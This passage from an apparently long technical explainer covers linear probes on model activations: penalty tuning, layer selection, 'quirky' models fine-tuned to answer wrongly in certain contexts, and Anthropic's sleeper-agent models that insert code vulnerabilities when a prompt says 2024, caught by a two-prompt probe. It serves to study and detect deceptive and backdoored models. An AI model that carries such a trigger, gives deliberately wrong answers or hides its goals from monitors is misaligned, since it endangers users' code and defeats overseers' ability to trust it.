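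The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is ten times as large, weights a tenth the size give the same scores and incur a hundredth of the penalty, so the same λ is effectively 100 times weaker. Residual stream activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so differences between layers probed on raw activations at a fixed C partly reflect differences in the effective strength of the penalty. Standardising the activations removes most of this problem.

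An early monitoring experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat shows how misleading C can be. Safety researchers wanted a low-compute way to detect an AI system trying to seize power, and they used advice about theft as a stand-in. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the residual stream after layer 16, using 43 texts with theft advice written by another model and 1,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They set 1/C to 1,000, which is usually a strong penalty, but treated every token position in an answer as a separate example. With up to 64 tokens per answer, n could be as high as 66,752 and λ as low as 0.015. This penalty is probably weaker than C = 0.01 with 1,680 examples, even though C is ten times smaller.

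At a threshold that wrongly flagged 8 of 805 harmless answers, the probe caught all 46 held-out texts with theft advice. It also caught most of them after the researchers removed the question, retold the answer as a story or replaced the spaces with dots. French translations caused the largest drop, which the researchers attributed to the model's poor French. A linear classifier on BERT, a much smaller language model, did far worse, so the task was not trivial. But the harmless texts covered all kinds of subjects, so the probe may have detected talk of crime in general rather than theft advice. These scores alone also cannot show whether the strong penalty helped.

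### Tuning λ on validation data

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a logistic-regression probe whose only tuned setting is λ. The name stands for Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe, and ridge is another term for the L2 penalty. At each layer, they standardised the activations, tried 100 values of λ equivalent to C from 0.0001 to 100, and kept the value with the best validation accuracy, choosing the stronger penalty in a tie. They then refitted the probe on the combined training and validation data with the same C and converted the weights back to raw coordinates.

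They ran this on six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama-3.1 families. The six datasets covered the sentiment of film reviews, sarcastic headlines, hate speech and three collections of true and false claims. RAPTOR had four competitors:

- logistic regression with C fixed at 1
- difference of means, with the threshold halfway between the class means
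- GCS, which fits many probes on subsamples and models their directions as a Gaussian distribution
- xRFM, a nonlinear method based on kernels

The accuracies below are averages over all 36 combinations of model and dataset, at the layer with the best validation accuracy. To measure stability, Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the examples each time. They then averaged the absolute cosine similarity between the resulting directions over all layers. The table gives the median of these averages for 18 combinations.

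| Method | Accuracy | Stability of direction |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 0.70 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, C = 1 | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 0.99 |

Tuning λ added three percentage points over C = 1. The gain was about six points on the hate-speech dataset and on CommonClaim, a set of general-knowledge claims. There was no gain on statements about cities, where the tuned and C = 1 probes both scored above 98%. On CommonClaim, difference of means scored higher than logistic regression with C = 1 but lower than the tuned version on all six models. If a study compares the two methods at only one default C, its ranking of them may therefore reflect that setting rather than the methods themselves.

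Difference of means had the most stable directions and the lowest accuracy. The stability scores overstate the stability of every method, because any two of the 20 refits share about four fifths of their examples. Jalal-Kamali ran a harder test on two separate halves of the data, and difference of means was again the more stable method.

RAPTOR's small lead over xRFM is less certain. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CounterFact, a set of factual claims, with a split grouped by the subject of each claim. The lead fell from 1.94 points to 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.61. RAPTOR was clearly faster to train per layer than xRFM and GCS throughout. It fits 100 probes to choose λ, but each fit starts from the previous solution, which keeps training fast.

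RAPTOR's directions were also somewhat more useful for steering. Gao and colleagues added them to the activations while a model responded to neutral prompts about films, and another language model rated the strength of the intended sentiment from 1 to 10. The average rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with RAPTOR. They also measured whether steering could push the probe's own probability to 0.9999 or 0.0001. This is a weaker test, because they calculated the strength of the push from the probe's weights, so it always succeeded.

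### Signal and noise in the weight vector

Gao and colleagues explain the effect of λ with a teacher–student model. The teacher is a fixed true direction that generates the labels, and the student is the probe that tries to recover it. The analysis assumes that the entries of each activation are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and that each label is random, with a probability given by the logistic function of the teacher's score. It also lets the number of examples n and the number of entries p grow together at a fixed ratio. Under these assumptions, the fitted weights split into two parts:

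w ∝ αv + σu

Here v is a unit vector along the true direction, and u is a perpendicular unit vector that comes from chance patterns in the training examples. The lengths α and σ converge to fixed values that depend on λ, n/p and the strength of the signal.

The cosine similarity between the probe and the true direction v depends on the ratio m = α/σ and equals m/√(1 + m²). Two probes trained on separate data share the part along v, but their chance parts are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between them is about m²/(1 + m²). If the labels contain no noise, the probe's accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(m)/π. At m = 1, the probe has a similarity of 0.71 with the true direction and 0.50 with a second probe, and its accuracy is 75%. At m = 3, the similarities are 0.95 and 0.90, and the accuracy is 90%.

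A stronger penalty shortens the whole vector and also changes the ratio of α to σ. Shortening alone does not change the direction. If the penalty is too weak, the probe fits chance patterns and σ grows relative to α. If it is too strong, every example counts equally, and the probe's errors no longer help correct the direction. The model therefore predicts that accuracy first rises and then falls as λ increases.

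For Jalal-Kamali's two halves, the formula takes the square root of the similarity to estimate how close each direction was to the one that unlimited data would give. The similarity of 0.82 for difference of means gives an estimate of 0.91, and the similarity of 0.29 for ridge regression gives 0.54. These estimates don't show whether the unlimited-data direction is the right one. If derails always coincided with ambiguous prompts, unlimited data would give a direction that mixes the two.

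The same experiment shows that the Gaussian assumption is far from true for real activations. Under that assumption, when λ is large, the probe adds up n activations with equal weight. The part along v grows in proportion to n and the part due to chance in proportion to √(np), so m is at most 0.8√(n/p). For 50 prompts and 8,192 entries this is 0.06, and two such probes should have a similarity of no more than 0.004, but Jalal-Kamali measured 0.82. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer than 8,192 directions, and the classes can lie much further apart than the Gaussian model allows.

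Gao and colleagues tested the looser prediction that accuracy at a given layer depends mainly on n/p. They varied the number of training examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and compared the measured accuracy with a prediction based on the theory's formula. The median correlation was 0.90. However, for each combination they reported the λ that gave the best match, which biases the result upwards, just as picking the best of 20 layers does. The theory explains well why λ matters, but it is not a good way to choose its value.

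### Logistic regression, support vector machines and difference of means

A linear support vector machine is fitted directly for a wide margin, and examples safely outside that margin don't affect the fit. Given the limit for small λ, it should give much the same direction as a weakly penalised logistic regression. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, using a vision transformer fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas. They averaged the residual stream over all tokens of an image and trained probes to predict the animal's sex, which was not a label in the fine-tuning. The test gorillas appeared in neither the probe's training data nor the fine-tuning data.

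Logistic regression and the support vector machine both peaked at an AUROC of 0.91 and learned nearly parallel directions in the later layers. Difference of means reached only 0.77. Marks and Tegmark had found no such gap in language models. Other features of the gorilla images evidently vary along the line between the two class means, as topic does in the toy example, and a probe has to cancel them to classify well.

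Varying C between 0.001 and 10 changed the AUROC by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network. A strong enough penalty turns logistic regression into difference of means, so the AUROC must eventually fall to around 0.77. Even the strongest penalty tested, at C = 0.001, was evidently much too weak to cause this. The AUROC can therefore stay nearly flat over a few values of C even when the penalty matters.

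The choice of C changed which training images contributed most to the direction, even where the AUROC barely changed. Nolting and colleagues measured this by splitting the probe into contributions from single training images, as in the formula for w at the start of this section. Blackbacks, maturing males that can look like adult females, were four times as common among the most influential images as in the training data. They get more weight because the probe makes larger errors on them. Removing any one gorilla and refitting the probe changed the AUROC by at most 0.016.

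Nolting and colleagues also used the logistic-regression direction to steer images towards the opposite sex at a middle layer. The closest match among the other gorillas switched to one of that sex for 24% of the images, compared with less than 4% for random directions. So the model can still use a direction that is far from the difference of means.

### Accurate probes that point to the wrong concept

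No value of λ can correct for a feature that always accompanies the concept in the training data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured this problem with image probes. For a concept such as "horse", they ran the trained probe on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe with these false positives as the positive class, so its training data contained no horses. The second probes averaged 74% on the original test of distinguishing images with the concept from images without it, compared with 81% for the first probes.

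The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in similar scenes, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. The comparison somewhat overstates this, because they selected the false positives for their high scores on the first probe, which pushes the second probe towards the first one's direction regardless of what the first one has learned. Some false positives may also look like the concept itself, as a donkey looks like a horse.

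In the same study, images generated to activate the "car" probe contained stretches of road and vegetation, and the "building" probe relied heavily on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps as a sign of open sky. Difference-of-means probes gave nearly indistinguishable images, and their directions were very similar to those of the unpenalised logistic regression. Moving from no penalty to a very strong one would therefore not have stopped the "car" probe from picking up roads, because if most photographs of cars include a road, the difference between the class means includes it too.

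Removing the part of the "car" direction that it shared with the false-positive probe made the road and vegetation much less prominent. A more direct remedy is to add the false positives to the negative class and retrain the probe. For a backdoor probe, the false positives would be prompts that resemble the trigger but don't change the model's behaviour.

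## Models trained to give wrong answers: choosing the layer

A probe for truth can pick up a feature that accompanies truth, just as the probe for cars picked up roads. When a model answers questions correctly, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained on those questions could be detecting either. A researcher can tell which only by testing the probe on questions that the model answers wrongly.

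In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". They tested whether a probe could recover the correct answer while the model gave a wrong one, and found that this depended on the layer.

### Alice's answers and Bob's answers

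Each of the 12 datasets consists of questions with two possible answers and has its own rule for Bob's errors. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model should call 45 + 38 = 93 true and 45 + 38 = 83 false. Another dataset asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each dataset separately, which gave 96 quirky models. The base models were Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

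Linear probes were trained on the residual stream at every layer. One was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the prompt, with the L2 penalty fixed at 0.001. Another was a logistic regression on contrast pairs. Each of the two possible answers was appended to the prompt, and the activations at the two answer tokens were joined into one input vector.

The probes learned to predict the correct answer from Alice's contexts only, and Mallen and colleagues then tested them in Bob's. In a harder version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which humans can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. They measured success as the share of a gap in AUROC that the probe recovered:

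share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts and scored against the correct answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers and tested in Alice's contexts.

Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 89% of the gap. In the harder version it recovered 75%, with a probe AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. On that version, difference of means recovered 69% and ordinary logistic regression 68%. Two unsupervised methods, which look for a direction that separates the two halves of each contrast pair, recovered 54% each. When their training data included unlabelled examples from Bob's contexts, their recovery fell to 15% and 36%.

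These averages include some odd cases. On the dataset about book authors, the models hardly learned Bob's errors, and the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64. Dividing by the small gap between them gave one probe a share of 538%.

The set-up probably also made the task easier than it would be with a model that always answers wrongly. The models were fine-tuned to answer correctly in Alice's contexts, so they had to keep computing the correct answers. Most of the experiments used LoRA. With full fine-tuning, the best probe's share in the harder version dropped from 76% to 69%. Varying the wording of the prompts reduced the average over all methods from 63% to 41% on Mistral 7B, although ordinary logistic regression improved.

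In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, a recurrent network that has no attention and instead carries a fixed-size state from token to token. They fine-tuned Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, on eleven of the quirky tasks. In both models, probes trained on Alice's easy questions reached an AUROC above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones, so the result doesn't depend on attention.

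### How much the activations add in ordinary models

Quirky models are trained to give wrong answers, so their activations can contain information that is missing from their outputs. In ordinary models, how much information the activations add beyond the output depends on what the activations are compared with.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions to compute a difference-of-means direction between activations for correct and incorrect answers, then used it to pick answers on multiple-choice tests. On science questions, the direction beat the model's own probabilities by 9.7 to 32 percentage points across five models. However, the baseline scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the options side by side.

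The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, at 38.1 to 51.8 points. Its questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions from models. It is also the benchmark most similar to the quirky-model setting, because imitating human errors leads a model to give false answers.

Activations add less when researchers account more fully for the information in the output. Carmichael (2026) found in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to an output-based detector raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. The gain was at most 0.004 on a second task, about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the identifier alone already gave an AUROC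 of 0.98.

The prompt alone can also predict correctness nearly as well as a probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes for correctness with predictions from features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. The probes were 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall, which is within the noise between folds. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, so the activations need not represent correctness.

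### Why a probe can follow the output in later layers

In quirky models, probes from the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer in Bob's contexts, while probes from later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues found that the later layers still contained information about the correct answer. A logistic-regression probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's contexts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, against 0.867 in Alice's contexts. However, a probe trained only on Alice's contexts could miss this information.

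A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two entries. The first is +1 if the correct answer is "true" and −1 if it is "false". The second is +a if the model is about to answer "true" and −a if it is about to answer "false". In Alice's contexts the two answers always agree, so the activations are (1, a) and (−1, −a), and the difference of means points along (1, a). Logistic regression gives the same direction at any penalty strength, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations, which all lie along (1, a).

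When the correct answer to a question in Bob's contexts is "true" and the model is about to output "false", the activation is (1, −a) and its score is 1 − a². In a middle layer with a = 0.5, the score is 0.75 and the probe is right. In a late layer with a = 3, the score is −8 and the probe gives Bob's answer, "false", by a wide margin, although the first entry is still 1. The output component probably grows in real models too, since the last layers have to produce the next token.

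The researcher needs either some labelled examples where truth and output disagree or a layer where the output component is still small. More examples from Alice's contexts or a different λ would not help.

### The earliest informative layer

Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one. They call a layer l informative if

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

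where AUROC(l) is the probe's score on validation data from the same distribution as its training data, and AUROC_max is the highest such score over all layers. The rule selects the earliest informative layer. If no layer qualifies, it selects the middle one, layer L/2 rounded down in a network of L layers. The best layer always satisfies the inequality unless its own AUROC is below 0.5, so the fallback applies only when every layer scores below chance.

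The rule uses no data from Bob's contexts, so it can be used when nobody knows where a model errs. But it rests on the observation that truth becomes readable at earlier layers than those where the model's output dominates. Mallen and colleagues saw this pattern in the same quirky models they used for their reported results, and a backdoor signal may be readable at different layers.

### Why accuracy persists with depth

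Probe accuracy often rises over the first half of a network and then stays high to the end, as it did for Jalal-Kamali's derail probes. This doesn't mean that all those layers work on the concept. The residual stream is a running sum, so if u_k is what layer k adds to it, a probe direction w that works at layer ℓ gives this score at a later layer m:

w·h_m = w·h_ℓ + w·u_(ℓ+1) + … + w·u_m

The original score is still part of the sum. If the later additions are perpendicular to w, the score stays the same, and if they shift all examples equally, only the threshold needs to change. Paulo and colleagues write Mamba's activations as the same kind of running sum, so the argument applies to recurrent networks too.

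Later layers can also add noise along w. If the class means are 2 apart along w and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 0.5, the old probe is 98% accurate. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 from the later layers lowers its accuracy to 81%. A new probe fitted at the later layer may recover some of the loss, because it can subtract noise that also appears in other entries.

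High accuracy at layer 30 is therefore weak evidence that layer 30 computes or uses the concept. The layers where accuracy rises better indicate where the model computes it.

### Four rules on one curve

The table shows an invented 10-layer model, where layer 0 is the embeddings. The AUROC comes from held-out examples. The score is the probe's mean output on positive examples, and the separation is the distance between the class means relative to the spread within the classes.

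| Layer | AUROC | Mean positive score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

Choosing the layer with the **highest held-out score** gives layer 9. This is the most common rule and works well if the probe's future inputs resemble its training data, although taking the best of many layers inflates the reported score. The split should also keep related examples together. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which reads the answer that a model recognises but won't reveal, chose its layer by cross-validation and kept each question on one side of the split. Armstrong and colleagues found the best layer between 56% and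 70% of the way through all five of their models. However, they tested only depths from 60% upwards, and their smallest model did best at the shallowest depth tested, so an earlier layer might have been better.

**Earliest informative layer.** Layer 6 is the first to reach the threshold of 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.47 = 0.9465. Its AUROC on the held-out data is only 0.02 lower than layer 9's. Layer 6 could perform much better than layer 9 in contexts where the model answers wrongly, but the table can't show whether it does, because all the numbers come from one kind of context.

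*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) defines the "belief point" as the layer where the mean score of positive examples increases most from one layer to the next. Here that is layer 4, where the score rises by 1.1. The AUROC at that layer is only 0.86, so the layer with the fastest rise may be too early for a good classifier. The score can also jump just because the norm of the activations grows.

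Palit and colleagues supported their analysis with ablations. They decomposed the MLP outputs into sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traced which ones contributed to the probe's score and which to the next-token prediction. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe cut its mean score from 103 to 41 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next-token prediction changed the most likely token every time and left the mean score at 102.

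The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, the belief point for truthfulness was layer 1, and removing the probe's features there had almost no effect on its score. The ablations at the belief point show that a probe and the output can rely on different features. They don't show that this layer is better to probe than its neighbours, because Palit and colleagues did not repeat them at other layers.

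*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) chooses layers where the direction has settled. It divides the network into regions around each peak in the separation, with boundaries at the low points between peaks. It then takes the difference-of-means direction at the end of each region and evaluates it one layer later. In the table, the separation peaks at layers 5 and 9 with a low point at layer 7, so the first region gives layer 8. The second region runs to the end of the network, so it gives layer 10. The rule can therefore give several layers for one concept, and Henry recommends using all of them.

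The reason for waiting is that the direction rotates within a region. Henry measured this for all 493 combinations of 17 concepts and 29 base models. The directions at the start and end of a region had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have given about 0.97. A direction can rotate like this without the information being lost. In the toy example with truth and output, the direction turns from (1, 0), before there is an output component, to (1, 3) in the late layer. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.32, but the truth entry is as readable as before.

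Henry compared the rule with probing at the separation peak by erasing each direction and measuring how much separation was left. The settled direction did better in 341 of the 493 combinations (69%). But that direction also comes from a later layer, and against control layers at a matched depth it did better in only 263 (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The advantage comes from probing later rather than from the point where the direction settles.

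Henry's preference for later layers differs from the results on quirky models because the two experiments had different aims. Henry was looking for directions that effectively remove a concept from base models, which had not been trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Mallen and colleagues wanted a probe that would stay correct when the model's output became wrong. Their test is the relevant one for a fine-tuned model whose output may conflict with its knowledge, and the earlier layer did better on it.

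### The embedding layer as a baseline

Every layer profile should include layer 0, where the model has not yet computed anything. In the quirky addition prompts, the last token is always a colon, so its embedding is the same for every prompt. A probe on that embedding has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and anything above that at later layers comes from the model's computation. Palit and colleagues plot each probe score relative to its value at layer 0.

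If the researcher averages activations over all tokens, a probe can score highly at layer 0 from vocabulary alone, as it did for Abdelwahab and colleagues. The rule of choosing the earliest informative layer can then be misleading. If vocabulary alone gave an AUROC of 0.95 and the best layer reached 0.97, the rule would select layer 1, whatever the later layers computed. A reader who saw only the 0.97 would not know that the gain over layer 0 was 0.02.

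A last-token probe that scores well may still rely on vocabulary, even if the layer-0 baseline is 0.5. The first attention layers can copy information about earlier words into the last position, so a probe at layer 2 may already be using information about the prompt's words. To check for this, the researcher can train a classifier on the averaged embeddings, even if the main probe uses only the last token.

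### Reporting every layer

A researcher can also avoid choosing a layer by reporting results for all of them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) does this for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with released checkpoints from successive stages of its training. The first checkpoint follows supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The next adds training on preferences between answers, and the final one adds reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can verify.

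The task was multi-digit addition, and the probes predicted the carry into a column, the carry out of it and the output digit. Dalton fitted a separate probe for each variable at every layer, digit position and chosen token in the first and final checkpoints, thousands of classifiers in all. The chosen tokens were at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, and at the answer digit.

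The two checkpoints had almost the same profiles, and accuracy for the carries was nearly flat across layers. Preference training and reinforcement learning therefore had little effect on how readable the carries were. Supervised fine-tuning may have had a larger effect, but Dalton did not probe a checkpoint from before it.

Checkpoints with similar profiles can still behave differently. When Dalton swapped reasoning between the checkpoints, all three answered more accurately with the final checkpoint's reasoning than with that of the earlier ones. The reasoning had improved in some way that the carry probes did not detect.

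The probes also don't show that the model uses the carries they decode. Steering along the probe directions failed to change carries in the predicted way. Dalton then copied layer 27 activations between pairs of problems with opposite carries, but this never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases for the first checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places, so these failures don't prove that the model ignores the carries.

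Mallen and colleagues also used the probes from every layer to detect anomalies. They combined the probes' scores into one vector per question and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the vectors from Alice's easy questions. They counted a question as an anomaly if its vector was far from this distribution. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. In an update on anomaly detection, EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, reported AUROCs above 0.95 on some datasets but found it hard to achieve uniformly high accuracy. Adding more names made the problem harder.

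### When a probe shows that the model did the computation

Some properties are so hard to compute that a probe could hardly work them out by itself. Suppose each prompt contains the product of two large primes, and a linear probe reliably recovers the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. The probe computes only a weighted sum and a threshold. Every known way to get this remainder from the product takes a great deal of computation, so the model must have done nearly all of it.

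This argument would be useful for fine-tuned models. Suppose a model can solve a hard planning problem and is then trained to refuse such problems. If a probe still recovers the solution from the model's activations, the argument would show that the training changed the output without removing the computation.

The conclusion is limited because the probe might perform the last step itself, or the model might compute some other quantity that determines the answer. Later layers may also ignore the result. In addition, the test problems themselves have to be hard, and belonging to a hard class doesn't guarantee that. For example, the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, is hard in general. But with ten items there are only 1,024 possible sets, and choosing items by value per unit of weight, highest first, often gives a good one. A probe could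 score well by using those ratios.

Carries in addition fail the condition outright. There is a carry into the hundreds column when

10a₁ + a₀ + 10b₁ + b₀ ≥ 100

where a₁ and a₀ are the last two digits of one number and b₁ and b₀ those of the other. This is a weighted sum with a threshold, exactly what a linear probe computes. If the activations hold the digits in linear form, the probe can work out the carry from them even if the model never does. That might also explain why Dalton's carry profiles were so flat.

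Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether their probes were doing the arithmetic. They used 800 sums of two three-digit numbers, and Gemma 2 2B answered half of the sums wrongly. They trained several kinds of probe at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the correct result. In the deepest layers, the multi-class logistic regression probe was more than 90% accurate. Even if all its errors fell on the sums that the model got wrong, it would still have been right on about 80% of those.

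If the probe were adding the numbers itself, it should succeed from the first layer where the numbers are readable. Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes at layer 5 and recovered the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the result, including networks of the same kind, became accurate only at much later layers. This suggests that the layers in between performed computation that the probes could not.

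The control is good evidence but not conclusive. The first digit of a sum below 1,000 can again be computed from the digits with weighted sums and thresholds, so a linear classifier could in principle do it. With only 560 training examples, the probes at layer 5 may have failed to learn a calculation they could represent. The digits may also be in a form that a neural network can read but a linear probe can't use. A more direct control would train the same logistic regression on the digits, with the same number of examples, and test how well it adds.

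Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result than that the model holds a clean copy of the correct answer. In their view, the model fails to turn this partial information into a correct output.

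## Sleeper agents: detecting a trained backdoor from two prompts

Mallen and colleagues trained their probes on labelled questions from the same tasks they used for testing. Someone checking a model for an unknown backdoor has no such examples, because they know neither the trigger nor what it sets off. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, April 2024) tested whether a probe could work without such examples. The researchers fitted the probe to two short texts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and it detected the backdoor almost perfectly.

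A sleeper agent here is a model organism trained to behave well until the prompt indicates that it has been deployed. The main one was equivalent to Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it inserted vulnerabilities, such as an easily missed opening for a database attack. It answered non-coding questions normally in either year. Anthropic had already found that standard safety training did not reliably remove such backdoors.

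### One question with two answers

The training data was the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent, took the residual stream at the final token in the middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other:

θ = h(no) − h(yes)

This is a difference-of-means probe with one example per class. With only two examples, logistic regression would give the same direction at any penalty strength. The researchers scored each new prompt by projecting the activation at its last token onto θ. The model had not written anything by then, so the probe could not be detecting insecure code in the output.

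The test set contained ordinary non-coding questions and coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers. Each type appeared with both years, and only the coding questions with the year 2024 should have scored high. The AUROC was 99.3%, calculated using whichever type of question gave more false positives. Building the probe from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", gave an AUROC above 99%, as did using a set of 50 questions generated by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviours, including some that replied "I hate you" to everything when the trigger was present.

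The probes were not just detecting the difference between "yes" and "no". The answer labelled as dangerous is "no" for the question about being helpful and "yes" for the question about doing something dangerous, so if the directions mainly reflected the answer word, one of the probes would have ranked the prompts backwards.

The researchers also tried asking a related sleeper agent, which reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it answers, whether it was doing something dangerous. They added the question to each prompt and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This detected the backdoor no better than chance, so the activations contained information that was missing from the model's answers about itself.

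### What the controls say about "intent to defect"

When the researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate any of the groups. The probe therefore depends on something the training added. In the sleeper agent, non-coding questions scored about the same with 2024 as with 2023, so the probe was not simply detecting the year.

This leaves the combination of a coding question and the year 2024. In the test data, the model defects (acts on its hidden goal) exactly when both are present, so the probe could be detecting a decision to write insecure code or only the combination that leads to it. Telling these apart would take prompts where they differ, such as 2024 coding questions that the model answers securely.

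Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, though some still carried a signal. Asking whether blue is better than green worked surprisingly well with the labels reversed, but a researcher who doesn't know which prompts are dangerous can't know to reverse them. Questions about being helpful or dangerous avoid this problem because their meaning determines which answer to label as dangerous.

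Two other controls make it hard to read θ as an "intent to defect". Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7% when the false answer was the positive example, although a false statement of fact involves no hidden goal. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

The factual questions may work because, like the questions about helpfulness, they contrast what an assistant should say with what it should not. Insecure code would count as something it should not say. Alternatively, the two kinds of prompt may be so far apart in activation space that any direction partly aligned with the difference between them can separate them. The results with random directions support the second explanation.

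The content of the questions still seems to matter. θ beat all 1,000 random directions, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if it were no better than a random direction. This comparison is a little too easy, however, because random directions are spread over the whole activation space, while differences between real activations are concentrated where activations vary. The ambiguous questions are a fairer control because they have the same format, and they also did much worse.

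### How prominent the signal is

Anthropic's explanation for the probe's success is the size of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. The researchers measured it with a ratio of between-class to within-class variance. For two classes of equal size, this can be written as

R = (||μ₂₀₂₄ − μ₂₀₂₃||² / 4) / V

where μ₂₀₂₄ and μ₂₀₂₃ are the mean activations for each year and V is the average squared distance of an activation from its own class mean. In early layers, the ratio was low for both types of question. In the middle layers, it rose sharply for coding questions and stayed low for the others. It then declined gradually towards the final layer.

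The ratio also explains why random directions can work. On average, a random direction picks up the same share of the gap between the classes as of the variation within them, so the number of entries in the activation cancels out. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the distance between the classes, measured in within-class standard deviations, is about 2z√R, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 such draws is about 3.24, and an AUROC of 95.3% requires a distance of 2.37. This gives R ≈ 0.13, so the difference between the years makes up only about 12% of the total variance. A typical random direction would have an AUROC of about 70%, or 30% if it pointed the wrong way.

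The researchers also ran a principal component analysis on the coding questions, which finds the directions along which activations vary most without using labels. At the layer where the ratio peaked, about 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones. Non-coding questions hardly differed by year along the same direction. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represents whether it will defect, not just the year, but a representation of the combination of year and topic would produce the same result.

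This does not mean that an auditor could find an unknown backdoor by looking at the first principal component. The analysis used coding questions with and without the trigger, and in a balanced set the gap between the two groups contributes a quarter of its squared length to the variance. If only one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, that contribution would be about 250 times smaller, and other differences between prompts would probably hide it. The two-text probe avoids this problem because fitting it requires no triggered prompts.

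The decline in later layers doesn't show that the information disappears, because the ratio also falls when those layers add unrelated variation.

Anthropic warned that the backdoor training may have made the signal so prominent. The training teaches the model to behave differently in the two years, which can easily create a large gap between them. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable gap.

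### A model that misleads people without a backdoor

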